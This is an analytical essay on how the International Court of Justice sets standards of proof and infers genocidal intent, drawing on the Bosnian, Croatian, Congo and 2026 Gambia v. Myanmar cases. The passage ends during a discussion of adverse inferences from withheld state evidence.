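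One of Ukraine's successful claims was that Russia had breached its treaty duty to investigate alleged financing of terrorism. Ukraine had given Russia information about suspects in Russia. The Court said the threshold for triggering the duty to investigate was relatively low. Ukraine had to prove only that it had supplied enough information to call for an investigation and that Russia had not carried one out, not that the suspects had financed terrorism. As in the Bosnian case, the lower threshold was part of the obligation itself.

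In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a case about a factory on a shared river, Judge Christopher Greenwood wrote that the balance of probabilities was the right standard for environmental claims because they did not involve charges of exceptional gravity.

The standard of proof can also change during a case. At the start, an applicant may ask for *provisional measures*, temporary orders that protect its rights until the judgment. To grant them, the Court needs to find only that the rights claimed are plausible and that there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. On that basis, it unanimously ordered Myanmar in January 2020 to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence, almost seven years before it found that genocide had taken place. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, notes that the press reported the first order in South Africa's case against Israel as a ruling on genocide,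 although the Court had made only a preliminary assessment.

The standard of proof drops again once the Court has found a state responsible and must decide compensation. In 2022, when the Court decided what Uganda owed for its part in the Congo war, it said that proving damage required less than proving responsibility and that this stage called for some flexibility. The war had destroyed records and made evidence about individual victims very difficult to collect. The DRC claimed compensation for 180,000 civilian deaths. The judges thought the evidence supported a figure between 10,000 and 15,000, and awarded a single sum of $225 million for all harm to people, including deaths, injuries, rape and displacement.

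This flexibility was justified because Uganda's responsibility was already settled, so the Court risked only setting the wrong amount, not condemning an innocent state. A strict standard would also have let Uganda benefit from the chaos that made the deaths hard to document. Even with the looser standard, the Court awarded a total of $325 million, including damages for property and natural resources, which was less than 3 per cent of the more than $11 billion that the DRC had asked for.

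Bills looked for a system in the Court's use of these standards, combining a quantitative review of its practice with detailed studies of selected cases. She found that the Court states and applies its standards inconsistently and seldom clearly justifies them. Still, it generally requires "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence for grave charges, and "sufficient" evidence, a more flexible requirement, in most other disputes. In boundary cases, it tends to choose the line the evidence makes most plausible. That makes sense, because the border has to run somewhere and the judges cannot simply dismiss the claim.

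She calls her explanation the "open-close" model. The Court is open to many considerations when deciding how much proof to require, but institutional limits and political sensitivities narrow its choice. It is cautious where a finding would threaten important state interests and more pragmatic where less is at stake.

### The case for a rising threshold

Judges have good reasons to be very sure before they make a finding of genocide. Such a finding does lasting damage to a country's reputation, even among people born after the killings. The Court's judgments are also final. A party can ask for revision within ten years of the judgment if it discovers a decisive new fact, but it cannot use that procedure to correct the Court's legal reasoning.

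But a judgment that wrongly clears a state is also final. In February 2017, a few days before the ten-year limit expired, Bosnia's former agent asked the Court to revise its 2007 judgment. The Court took no action because Bosnia's divided presidency had not authorized the request. Even if Serbia did direct the massacre, Bosnia can no longer reopen the case.

Another argument for stronger proof is that the Court's jurisdiction depends on states' consent. If the Court seemed willing to condemn states on weak evidence, governments might refuse to accept its jurisdiction. A state can do this even while joining the Genocide Convention, by entering a reservation to Article IX. The United States entered one when it ratified the Convention in 1988, and the Court dismissed Yugoslavia's genocide claim against it in 1999 because of that reservation.

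*The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) reports that Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, publicly warned the Court shortly before the Myanmar judgment not to lower the standard of proof. Waltz argued that others could later use a weaker standard against the United States and its allies. American allies that have accepted Article IX do face that risk, but the United States' reservation largely protects it.

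Bills's findings suggest that concern for states' interests influences the judges, but the argument from consent does not fully justify the higher standard. Victims' governments have consented too, and they may lose interest in a court where the gravest claims hardly ever succeed. The argument also does not show that states would accept jurisdiction over genocide only if the standard of proof were close to certainty.

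The last argument is about consistency with criminal courts. The ICJ and the Yugoslavia tribunal examined the same massacre. If the ICJ had applied the balance of probabilities, it could have found genocide in towns where the tribunal had ruled that the prosecution had not proved it. The two courts would then have appeared to contradict each other about the most serious crime there is.

National legal systems allow this sort of difference. An American jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and another jury found him liable for the same deaths in a civil case in 1997. The verdicts were compatible because the second jury needed less certainty. International criminal courts also decide a narrower question than the ICJ does, which is whether a particular person is guilty. In 2004 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber held that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica but found insufficient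 proof that General Radislav Krstić had shared the intent to commit it, so it convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead.

### Objections to it

Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt largely because they can imprison people, and because a prosecutor with police and forensic laboratories usually has far more resources than the defendant. Neither reason applies well to the ICJ. It cannot imprison anybody, and in 2007 it said that a state's responsibility under the Genocide Convention is not criminal in nature. It can order a state to stop a violation, pay compensation or prosecute suspects. The accused state also often has the advantage in resources, because it may control the sites, the archives and many of the witnesses.

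This objection seems right about where the criminal standard comes from, but a government that the Court finds responsible for genocide still faces stigma, and the fact that its responsibility is technically civil does little to reduce it.

Critics also complain that the gravest wrongs become the hardest to prove. Opinio Juris argued in May 2026 that the requirement of fully conclusive evidence, together with the strict rule for inferring intent, was structurally designed to make genocide findings rare. A state planning an atrocity also has more reason to destroy documents than one planning a minor border encroachment, so a threshold that rises with the gravity of the charge is highest where the evidence is likely to be worst.

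The gravity of a charge also makes it more harmful to miss a real case. A court that wrongly clears a state of genocide fails the survivors and may encourage others, so the seriousness of the charge does not automatically favour the respondent. An argument for a high threshold has to consider the risks of both wrongly condemning a state and wrongly clearing one, however it balances them.

The third objection is that people confuse gravity with unlikelihood. Judges often say that serious wrongdoing needs stronger evidence because it is rare. In a 2001 English case, Lord Hoffmann observed that it would take better evidence to persuade someone that an animal in Regent's Park, in central London, was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian dog. The standard of proof is the same for both, but lionesses are rarer there. Baroness Hale answered in *In re B* (2008) that if somebody sees the animal in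 London Zoo, next to the open lions' enclosure, it may well be more likely to be a lion. The House of Lords held in that case that the seriousness of an allegation does not change the civil standard.

The customs post example illustrates the same point with numbers. Suppose the evidence is 30 times as likely to exist if B's soldiers burned the post as if they did not. If armies in the region almost never attack customs posts, a judge might begin by giving the accusation a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99. The evidence raises the odds to 30 to 99, or about 23 per cent. But if B's soldiers have already burned several posts that month, the judge might begin at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. The same evidence then raises the odds to 30 to 3, or about 91 per cent, even though the accusation is no less grave.

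A judge who considers how rare an offence is when weighing the evidence should not also raise the standard of proof because of that rarity, since this would count it twice. Few governments commit genocide in any given year, but the Court usually hears such a claim after investigators have documented mass killings of members of one group. Genocide is much more likely in those circumstances than in a country chosen at random.

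The argument from stigma and finality is the argument for a high threshold that best survives these objections. It rests on the harm of a false finding, so it does not require genocide to be improbable or the ICJ to resemble a criminal court. It applies only to findings that carry the stigma, so it gives the Court much less reason to demand near certainty on whether a state failed to investigate or to pass a law.

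### The standard in the Myanmar judgment

The Court had an opportunity to change its approach in 2026. At the January hearings, Judges Hilary Charlesworth and Mahmoud Hmoud asked the parties about the distinction between state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility. According to Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026), the distinction came up repeatedly in the oral arguments, mostly in connection with the standard of proof.

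The Gambia's case did not depend on a lower standard of proof. According to Courthouse News, its counsel Philippe Sands ended by asking whether the Court was "fully convinced" that there had been genocide. This was tactically sensible, because Myanmar could easily have dismissed a judgment against it that rested on a weaker standard.

In paragraph 80, the Court reaffirmed that genocide requires fully conclusive evidence and that the necessary level of certainty depends on the seriousness of the allegation. Milanovic writes in EJIL: Talk! that Charlesworth had invited the Court to take a different approach. He says she regards the existing standard as specific to genocide, whereas he thinks it would apply equally to war crimes and crimes against humanity. He also says the Court avoided the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" in the Bosnian and Croatian cases because of its association with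 criminal trials, but applied the same standard in practice.

Milanovic's reading is more principled. If the threshold depends on gravity, a government that exterminates its political opponents should not be easier to condemn than one that exterminates an ethnic minority, even though the Genocide Convention does not protect political groups. But the Court's 2005 judgment on the Congo war supports Charlesworth's reading. The judges relied on agreement among reports from credible sources to find that Ugandan troops had committed massive human rights violations. They also found "convincing evidence" that the troops had trained child soldiers, and did not require the evidence to be "fully conclusive". The Court had not yet coined that phrase, so the judgment does not settle the matter, but it shows the Court condemning grave atrocities on what sounds like a lower standard.

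The standard still had some effect in the Myanmar case, because The Gambia's allegation about measures to prevent births did not meet it. Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026) lists such measures among the acts the Court found. This appears to be a mistake, because the finding that the proof was inconclusive is in paragraph 372, which the ICJ's table of contents places at the end of the discussion of births.

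The six dissenting judges accused the majority of formally keeping to the earlier case law while undermining it in practice. In EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic sees some truth in this description. He thinks the Court assessed the evidence much more flexibly than in its earlier genocide cases, but he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. A standard such as "fully convinced" allows this flexibility because it describes the judges' state of mind without specifying what evidence should produce it. Nine judges were fully convinced that Myanmar's forces had acted with genocidal intent. The other six had no doubt that those forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain their conduct.

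## Inferring intent by ruling out other explanations

The judges in the Myanmar case disagreed much less about what soldiers had done to the Rohingya than about what the soldiers were trying to achieve. Killing members of an ethnic group is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy the group "in whole or in part". Lawyers call this *special intent* (*dolus specialis*), and genocide by killing requires it in addition to the intent to kill. Soldiers who shoot villagers because of their ethnicity may be committing a crime against humanity, but the ICJ held in 2007 that such killings are genocide only if the killers intend to destroy the group itself, or a substantial part of it.

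### Why intent is nearly always inferred

A government that intends genocide seldom admits it. The legal commentator David Allen Green points out in *Genocide, in all the circumstances* that a document setting out the intent is unlikely to exist, and that governments tend to hide genocide behind euphemisms. For example, the minutes of the Wannsee Conference in January 1942, where officials co-ordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, refer to "evacuation".

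Even a leader's own words may be ambiguous. In its counter-claim against Croatia, Serbia relied on the transcript of a July 1995 meeting at which Croatia's president, Franjo Tuđman, talked of striking the Serbs so hard that they would practically disappear. The ICJ understood him to be planning a military defeat that might, at most, also make Serb civilians leave. In September 2017 Myanmar's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, called the "Bengali problem" an unfinished job, using a name for the Rohingya that implies they are foreigners. He could have meant that the army would drive them out or that it would kill them.

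Judges therefore usually have to infer intent from what the forces did. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda accepted this approach in 1998, in the first genocide conviction by an international court. It said that, without a confession, a person's intent could be inferred from facts such as the scale of the atrocities and the deliberate choice of victims from one group.

### From "could only point" to "reasonably"

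Such reasoning is risky because the same conduct may fit several aims. In its case against Serbia, Bosnia argued that the pattern of atrocities in many towns over several years itself showed genocidal intent. In paragraph 373 of the 2007 judgment, the Court said that an applicant must show intent convincingly from the particular circumstances, unless it can prove a general plan to destroy the group. A pattern of conduct would count as evidence of intent only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent".

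Bosnia also relied on what looked like a plan, a list of strategic goals that the Bosnian Serb assembly had adopted in May 1992. The first goal was to separate the Serbs from the other two national communities. The judges answered that the Serbs could achieve this by expelling people, so the document did not show that they meant to destroy anyone.

Taken literally, "could only point" is almost impossible to satisfy, because somebody can always imagine another explanation. In paragraph 148 of its 2015 judgment in *Croatia v. Serbia*, the Court said that this earlier wording had always implied a requirement of reasonableness, without which nobody could ever reach a conclusion by inference. The Court called it "necessary and sufficient" for an applicant who relies on such a pattern to show that genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference.

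The word "sufficient" helps applicants because, once they have eliminated every other reasonable explanation, they need not also produce an order or a plan. The Court considered its test substantially the same as the one the Yugoslavia tribunal had used to convict General Zdravko Tolimir over Srebrenica. Myanmar later urged the judges to use such case law with discernment rather than automatically. But as Opinio Juris noted in February 2026, the Court's reading of genocidal intent largely copies that of the criminal tribunals.

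### How Croatia proved killings and still lost

In 2015 the Court was convinced that the Yugoslav army and Serb forces had committed two of the acts listed in the Convention by killing many Croats and seriously injuring others. Croatia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide therefore depended on intent.

Croatia put forward 17 factors that it said revealed a genocidal pattern. The judges focused on a few of them, including the scale and systematic nature of the attacks and the targeting of Croats. In *Awful but Lawful?* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Lizaveta Tarasevich highlights another, the allegation that the attacks caused casualties and damage far beyond what military necessity justified.

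The Court did find a pattern in which Serb forces attacked a place, occupied it, created a climate of fear through killings and abuse, and then drove out the remaining Croats. But this pattern suggested a different aim, which was to create an ethnically homogeneous Serb territory by using violence to make people leave. The Yugoslavia tribunal had also identified this aim. The forces mostly expelled the Croat civilians who came under their control, although they could have killed many more. Even the worst massacre at Vukovar, the shooting of prisoners at a farm at Ovčara, seemed to the judges to be aimed at punishing enemy fighters.

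The number of alleged deaths also weakened Croatia's case. Croatia alleged 12,500 deaths. Without deciding whether this figure was right, the Court said it was small compared with the part of the group that the forces had allegedly targeted, which the Court put at between 1.7 and 1.8 million people. It rejected the claim by fifteen votes to two.

Most of Croatia's evidence was consistent with both an intent to destroy an ethnic group and an intent to expel it. A campaign of expulsion is also likely to be systematic, to select its victims by ethnicity and to cause far more damage than a military operation would need. More evidence of the same kind would have supported both explanations, so it would not have helped the judges choose between them.

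### The rule of inference and the standard of proof

People often confuse the only reasonable inference test with the requirement of fully conclusive evidence. Martin, who wrote his primer just before the Myanmar judgment, separates three questions that he thinks people conflate in public debate: how certain the judges must be, what they may infer from conduct, and whether "intent" means purpose or only knowledge of what will happen.

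The standard of proof applies to every disputed element of the charge, including whether soldiers killed people in a certain village. The rule of inference applies only to the step from those proved facts to intent. An applicant with an authentic order to exterminate a group would not need the rule of inference, but it would still have to meet the standard of proof. An applicant may also prove every killing conclusively and still lose, as Croatia did, because the killings could be explained without genocidal intent.

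The standard of proof and the only reasonable inference test are nevertheless connected. If a judge thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an army intended to destroy a group and a 30 per cent chance that it only wanted to drive the group away, the claim succeeds on the balance of probabilities. It fails the only reasonable inference test, because the second explanation is still a serious possibility. A court could hardly adopt the balance of probabilities for genocide and keep this test unchanged. The applicant could then win with any direct evidence that made intent more likely than not, but would need circumstantial evidence that made it nearly certain.

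Martin's third question can matter just as much. If knowledge were enough, a commander who expelled a group into a desert knowing that most of them would die would have genocidal intent even if he only wanted their land. The Court has looked for purpose, so expulsion remains available as an explanation other than genocide.

### Six states ask for a workable test

In November 2023 six governments, those of Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands, submitted a joint declaration in the Myanmar case. The Court's Statute allows parties to a treaty to intervene when the treaty's meaning is in dispute, but they may argue only about interpretation, not about the facts. The six governments therefore took no position on whether Myanmar had committed genocide.

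They asked the judges to apply the test in a balanced way, not to abandon it. This approach would recognise how serious genocide is without setting the threshold for inferring intent so high that findings of genocide became "near-impossible". They proposed that the Court weigh all the evidence together, discard any explanation that the evidence does not reasonably support, and consider only the remaining explanations as alternatives to genocidal intent. They also argued that attacks on children and sexual violence can help to show an intent to destroy a group.

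The six states' advice to discard unsupported explanations is sound. A respondent's lawyers can always think of another motive, and the word "reasonably" would have no effect if they only had to mention one. But this advice does not help with the hardest cases. In Croatia's case, there was ample evidence that Serb forces had wanted to expel the Croats, so that explanation would not have been discarded.

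### The finding against Myanmar

On 25 August 2017, fighters from the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army attacked police and army posts in northern Rakhine State. Myanmar's army and police responded with what they called clearance operations. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, and the Court found that the forces had wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*.

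The ICJ held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The majority was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces had intended to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population. It consisted of President Yuji Iwasawa, Judges Charlesworth, Brant, Gómez Robledo, Cleveland, Aurescu, Tladi and Hmoud, and Navi Pillay, the judge The Gambia had chosen.

The Court first had to decide which acts on the Convention's list had taken place. Paul, in *The Rohingya Aftershock*, reports that the Court found three: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures intended to prevent births. The Gambia failed to prove the fourth act it alleged, deliberately imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically. Khaled Elmahmoud explains in EJIL:Talk!'s *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (2026) that The Gambia had not shown the conditions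 were objectively capable of destroying a substantial part of the Rohingya.

The claim about births succeeded. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes the Court's conclusion that the security forces "acted with the intent to prevent births among" the Rohingya. The Court's finding that one act lacked conclusive proof is easy to misread as being about births because it comes at the end of the passage on births, in paragraph 372, but that paragraph also ends the Court's whole discussion of the acts.

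### The factors behind the inference

None of these acts would be genocide without the intent to destroy. The Gambia had asked the Court to deduce that intent from a pattern of conduct. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, The Gambia used indicators from the 2015 judgment, namely the scale, nature and gravity of the attacks and the targeting of a protected group. In paragraphs 390 to 437, the Court grouped the evidence under four headings.

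The Court considered the context, which included Myanmar's decades-long restrictions on the Rohingya's citizenship, marriages and movements, the army's earlier operations against them, and their forced displacement. deHahn quotes the finding that the state's conduct had portrayed them "both as subhuman and as a violent threat". Context is relatively weak evidence by itself, because many governments persecute minorities without trying to destroy them. But a genocidal aim is more plausible when the army has a history of hostility to the victims. The Court could use the hate speech as context even though it rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide.

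Security forces burned Rohingya homes while non-Rohingya areas in the same places "remained untouched", so the fires are very unlikely to have been accidental or to have spread from the fighting. The authorities then cleared the burnt villages and organised the settlement of other ethnic groups on the land. Green quotes the Court's description of this as a "deliberate, organized process".

**Acts against the foundations of the group.** Soldiers committed sexual violence that the Court said had degraded the victims and their communities "to an extreme degree". They also attacked children, and witnesses described soldiers taking infants from their mothers' laps and throwing them into a river. The Court found it difficult to explain the targeting of children "on any basis other than their membership in the protected group". Strictly, this shows only that the soldiers chose their victims because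 they were Rohingya, which the Court had held in 2007 was not enough to prove genocidal intent. The attacks are stronger evidence of that intent because a group depends on its children to survive and an infant poses no military threat.

The security forces acted in similar ways in different villages, which suggests that they were not out of control. Paul puts the targeted population at about 815,000. The Court accepted that 10,000 or more people died, which is roughly 1.2 per cent of that population, and deHahn gives the same percentage.

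These factors overlap with the ones that did not help Croatia. The main new elements are the group of acts against the foundations of the community and the prominence the Court gave that group.

### Counter-insurgency as an explanation

The Court set out the test in paragraphs 438 to 443, then considered whether anything else could explain Myanmar's conduct. Myanmar said it had been fighting terrorists. Philippe Sands, for The Gambia, answered at the January hearings that Myanmar "merely asserts" this motive. He argued that the campaign's scale and systematic nature went far beyond any military goal, according to The New York Times' *Myanmar* (2026).

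The Court accepted that the armed group had attacked the posts, so the explanation had some basis in fact. But it found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". The Court found that security forces had systematically shot at people fleeing their villages and had burned others inside their houses. An army looking for fighters might search or even destroy a village, but it gains no military advantage by killing babies.

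Milanovic adds in EJIL: Talk! that soldiers had the vast majority of the victims in their power when they killed or attacked them. Myanmar therefore could not plausibly claim that these people were unintended casualties of attacks on military targets. He welcomes the Court's clarification that a killing can count as an act of genocide even if the laws of war permitted it. Whether an army complied with those laws can still be evidence of its intent.

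### Two purposes at the same time

Forced displacement was a harder alternative to rule out, because Myanmar's forces clearly wanted the Rohingya to leave. This does not by itself defeat a claim of genocide. Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but the perpetrators may have had other aims as well. For example, a government that wants a group's land may decide to obtain it by destroying part of the group and frightening the rest away.

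Suppose that, in the customs post example, A has proved that B's soldiers started the fire that killed six customs officers. A says the soldiers meant to kill the officers, while B says they only wanted to stop A from collecting duties. If the soldiers barred the doors from outside, both claims could be largely true, because they could have killed the officers in order to stop the collection. If they warned the officers and left the doors open, B's explanation would count strongly against an intent to kill. The motive is the same in both cases, so the judges have to look at how the soldiers acted on it.

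At Srebrenica, for example, Bosnian Serb forces bussed roughly 25,000 women, children and elderly people out of the enclave while they killed the men and boys. The Yugoslavia tribunal reasoned that the expulsion did not disprove genocide, because killing the men and removing everyone else would together prevent the community from ever re-establishing itself there.

Both sides of the Court accepted this principle in 2026. Milanovic considers this clarification the most important in the judgment. He writes in EJIL: Talk! that scholars had mostly taken the same view, but that the amount of confusion about it was "frankly astonishing". The judges still had to decide whether the evidence showed that Myanmar intended to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya as well as to expel them.

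### The dissenters' case

Vice-President Sebutinde and Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte dissented together with Claus Kress, the judge Myanmar had chosen. They thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for what had happened.

The dissenters' central charge was that the majority had repeated the wording of the Bosnian and Croatian judgments while applying it more loosely. According to Milanovic's summary in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), posted on the day of the judgment, they objected that the majority had read "destruction" somewhat more flexibly and had been much more flexible about evidence, and so had relied on factors that blur the difference between genocide and the crimes against humanity of persecution and forcible displacement. The dissenters thought that even if everything the United Nations investigators had collected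 were fully proved, genocidal intent would still not be the only reasonable inference.

Much of the evidence supports other explanations. One would expect discriminatory laws, hate speech, burnt villages and the settlement of other people on the land from a government that wants to get rid of a minority, whether or not it wants to destroy that minority. Contrary to Green's argument, a policy of expulsion also seems to explain the replacement of Rohingya villages, since a government that expels people to take their land has an obvious reason to build on it. The Court also listed forced displacement among the factors pointing towards genocidal intent, whereas in 2015 displacement had been its main reason for rejecting such intent.

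They can also argue from the comparison of deaths. On Croatia's own figures, Serb forces had killed about 0.7 per cent of the population they targeted, which the Court called small. In Myanmar the share was about 1.2 per cent, but the difference does not obviously show that the campaign aimed to destroy the group rather than expel it. Most of the Rohingya in the area escaped alive, and the majority itself was not satisfied that the conditions imposed on them were capable of destroying a substantial part of the group.

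Collective punishment helps to explain evidence that expulsion does not. An army that only wanted people to leave would have little reason to shoot them as they left, but an army taking revenge for attacks on its posts might. Together, the two motives could account for most of what happened.

The dissenters also objected to how the majority treated suffering. EJIL:Talk! reports that, in certain circumstances, the Court counted harm from displacement, such as family separation and long-term inability to return, towards serious mental harm. In paragraph 22 of their opinion, the six doubted that the evidence showed severe enough harm and warned against treating suffering caused by displacement as an element of genocide.

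Their accusation of inconsistency carries some weight because Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham and Xue had all sat in Croatia's case, and Tomka and Abraham had also sat in Bosnia's. No member of the 2026 majority had sat in either. The wishes of the judges' governments don't easily explain the split either, because Abraham is French, Nolte and Kress are German, and France and Germany had both joined the 2023 declaration asking for a workable test.

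Outside the Court, Cohen and Shany (2026) similarly argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that blurring these categories will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protections. If every brutal expulsion counted as genocide, governments might resist the label more strongly and take the duty to prevent it less seriously.

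### Replies to the dissent

The majority could treat displacement as evidence of genocidal intent as well as a competing explanation. In its 2007 judgment, the Court had already said that ethnic cleansing can occur alongside acts of genocide and can be significant evidence of the intent behind them. Listing displacement as a factor was therefore consistent with the earlier case law, as long as the Court did not treat it as sufficient by itself.

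The cases also differed in their facts. In Croatia, the forces typically used violence to make civilians leave and then let them go or transported them. In Rakhine State, the forces kept shooting at people who were already fleeing, and the killing of infants and children was an important part of the Court's findings. These facts fit an intent to destroy better than an intent to expel. The deaths in Rakhine State were also concentrated in a much shorter period.

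Collective punishment is a weaker alternative explanation than it seems, because it describes the army's motive and leaves open what the army intended to do to the Rohingya. If the army decided to punish them by destroying a substantial part of the group, it committed genocide. The explanation defeats the genocide claim only if the army intended something less than destruction, such as killing enough people to terrify the rest. The dissenters could reasonably say that the evidence does not exclude that intent.

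Milanovic agrees with the dissenters that the Court was more flexible about evidence than before, but he considers this legitimate on the whole. He thinks the Court's definition of intent is essentially the old one, with "a bit of interpretative loosening". He declines to say whether he would have decided the same way, and acknowledges that the judges' values and his own inevitably affect the answer.

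The lack of earlier criminal judgments in the Myanmar case probably explains some of the difference, although it does not show that the judges were right. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the ICJ had a strong reason to stay consistent with the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had convicted nobody of genocide in Croatia. No criminal court had tried Myanmar's generals, so the judges had to assess the evidence of intent for themselves and might therefore be less restrained.

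Each judge has to decide which inferences are reasonable, and the Court then votes, so the finding could stand even though six of the fifteen judges thought another inference was reasonable. If their disagreement were enough to prove that it was, a single dissenter could veto any such finding. Even criminal courts do not give a dissenter that power. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Tolimir of genocide by two votes to one, in the same judgment whose test the ICJ adopted. Still, such a large minority suggests that the question was much closer than the phrase "fully convinced" implies.

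The majority is more persuasive about counter-insurgency and about the evidence that soldiers killed children and people who were fleeing, but the dissenters have the better argument on most other points. The result therefore depends on whether those killings were frequent and organised enough to show an aim beyond terror and expulsion.

### Klamberg's method for testing alternatives

Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, argues that judges need a method for dealing with alternative explanations. In his account, the judges agreed that genocidal intent does not have to be the only intent but disagreed about which inferences the evidence permitted. He proposes that courts test whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

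Applied to the Myanmar case, his method might produce these answers:

| Explanation | Does the evidence support it? | Would it exclude an intent to destroy? |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-insurgency | Partly. An armed group had attacked the posts, but much of the violence had no military use | Only if it accounted for the violence against civilians too |
| Forced displacement | Strongly. More than 700,000 people fled, and others settled on their land | Not by itself, because an army can destroy part of a group while expelling the rest |
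| Collective punishment | Partly. The operations followed the attacks and fell on whole villages | Only if the punishment was meant to stop short of destruction |

The method would prevent the common mistakes of letting a respondent win simply by naming a motive the evidence does not support, or by proving a motive that is compatible with genocide.

Stopping after the second question would be dangerous, though, because almost any aim can coexist with an intent to destroy. Expulsion did not logically exclude genocide in Croatia's case either. A court that set aside every alternative merely because it was compatible with genocide could eliminate them all with little positive evidence of genocidal intent.

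A judge should therefore also ask what the alternative leaves unexplained. In 2015 the Court concluded that the wish to expel the Croats explained the pattern of violence, so it did not need to infer a further aim. In the customs post example, the wish to stop the collection of duties explains the fire but not the barred doors. In The Gambia's case, the attacks on infants and fleeing families have the same role as the barred doors, and the judges' disagreement is easiest to understand as one about whether expulsion and punishment could explain those attacks.

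### Reactions and later cases

Hundreds of victims and survivors celebrated as Iwasawa read out the ruling, according to Justice in Conflict. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment".

The Court ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, give back or replace their property, and pay compensation where this is not enough. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done. Paul doubts that much will change soon for the 1.2 million people in the camps at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, and notes that the Court did not order Myanmar to grant them citizenship.

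Lawyers are also studying the judgment for its effect on South Africa's genocide case against Israel over Gaza. Milanovic thinks the more flexible approach to evidence clearly matters for that case, but so does the Court's changing membership. He also observes that most deaths in Gaza resulted from the hostilities themselves, whereas Myanmar's soldiers mostly killed people already in their power. South Africa will therefore face a military explanation that is harder to dismiss than Myanmar's was, and the judges will have to decide how far Israel's compliance or non-compliance with the laws of war helps to show its intent.

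## When a state withholds evidence or refuses access

The judges in the Myanmar case had to work from interviews, satellite images and leaked material partly because Myanmar never let United Nations investigators into Rakhine State. When a government keeps investigators out, redacts the minutes of its meetings or stays away from the hearing, its opponent will usually argue that it has something to hide and ask for an *adverse inference*, a conclusion that a court draws against a party for withholding evidence or refusing access. The ICJ can draw such inferences but has been very reluctant to do so.

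### A request without a penalty

If a government refuses a request for documents or explanations under Article 49 of the Statute, the article provides only that "formal note shall be taken of any refusal". The Court cannot fine the government, seize the document or award the case to the other side. The Statute does not specify whether the formal note is merely a record or can be the basis for an adverse inference.

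The Yugoslavia tribunal had stronger powers. In 1997, in the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, its appeals chamber held that the tribunal could issue binding orders to states for documents and report any state that disobeyed to the Security Council. The chamber also held that a state could not refuse merely by invoking national security, but it allowed safeguards such as having a single judge read sensitive papers in private.

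The ICJ has no established procedure of that kind. It can close a hearing to the public, but the opposing state would normally still see any document the judges relied on, and that may be the state the document's owner wants to keep it from. Governments therefore have a respectable reason to refuse, which makes their refusals harder to interpret.

### Britain's naval orders

The United Kingdom, the applicant in the Corfu Channel case, was the first state to refuse to produce evidence. Albania argued that the British squadron's passage through its waters on 22 October 1946 was not innocent because the ships had come to intimidate Albania and study its defences. In a report written the day after the passage, the commander of HMS *Volage* said that the ships had made the most of their opportunities to study the Albanian defences at close range. He also referred to a set of orders called XCU.

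The Court used Article 49 to request the orders. Britain's agent refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and British witnesses declined to answer questions about them. The ICJ (1949) said that it could not know what the orders contained, but that it could not draw from the refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise".

The judges therefore looked at what the ships had done. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and they did not open fire even after two of them struck mines. Britain's agent said the orders dealt only with what to do if the Albanians fired. The commander of *Volage* testified that they contained information about positions from which the Albanians might fire. The Court thought this testimony did not show that the ships had orders to reconnoitre the coast. It considered the crews justified in making observations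 after the explosions, since they had reason to fear an attack. By fourteen votes to two, it held that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

Britain's refusal to produce the orders was weak evidence against it, because navies keep operational orders secret whether or not the orders are lawful. But the Court's reasoning has a gap, because the events showed how the squadron behaved, while Albania's complaint was partly about the squadron's purpose. The orders were the best evidence of that purpose. The Court also took some account of what British officers said about the orders, even though Britain would not let anyone check them. It could have refused to count those statements in Britain's favour without assuming anything worse about the orders.

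### Serbia's blacked-out minutes

The documents at issue in the Bosnian case, the records of the Supreme Defence Council, mattered more. The political leaders of Serbia and Montenegro directed the Yugoslav army through the Council. Serbia had given the records to the Yugoslavia tribunal, which agreed to keep parts of them confidential. The version available to Bosnia had those parts blacked out. Serbia said that the Council had classified the documents as a military secret and that the government had also decided they concerned national security.

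In December 2005, two months before the hearings, Bosnia asked the ICJ to call for the full text under Article 49. The Court declined at that stage but reserved the right to do so later. Bosnia asked again during the hearings. It argued that Serbia would otherwise have an overriding advantage, and that Serbia's refusal should reverse the burden of proof, particularly on whether the killers' acts were attributable to Serbia.

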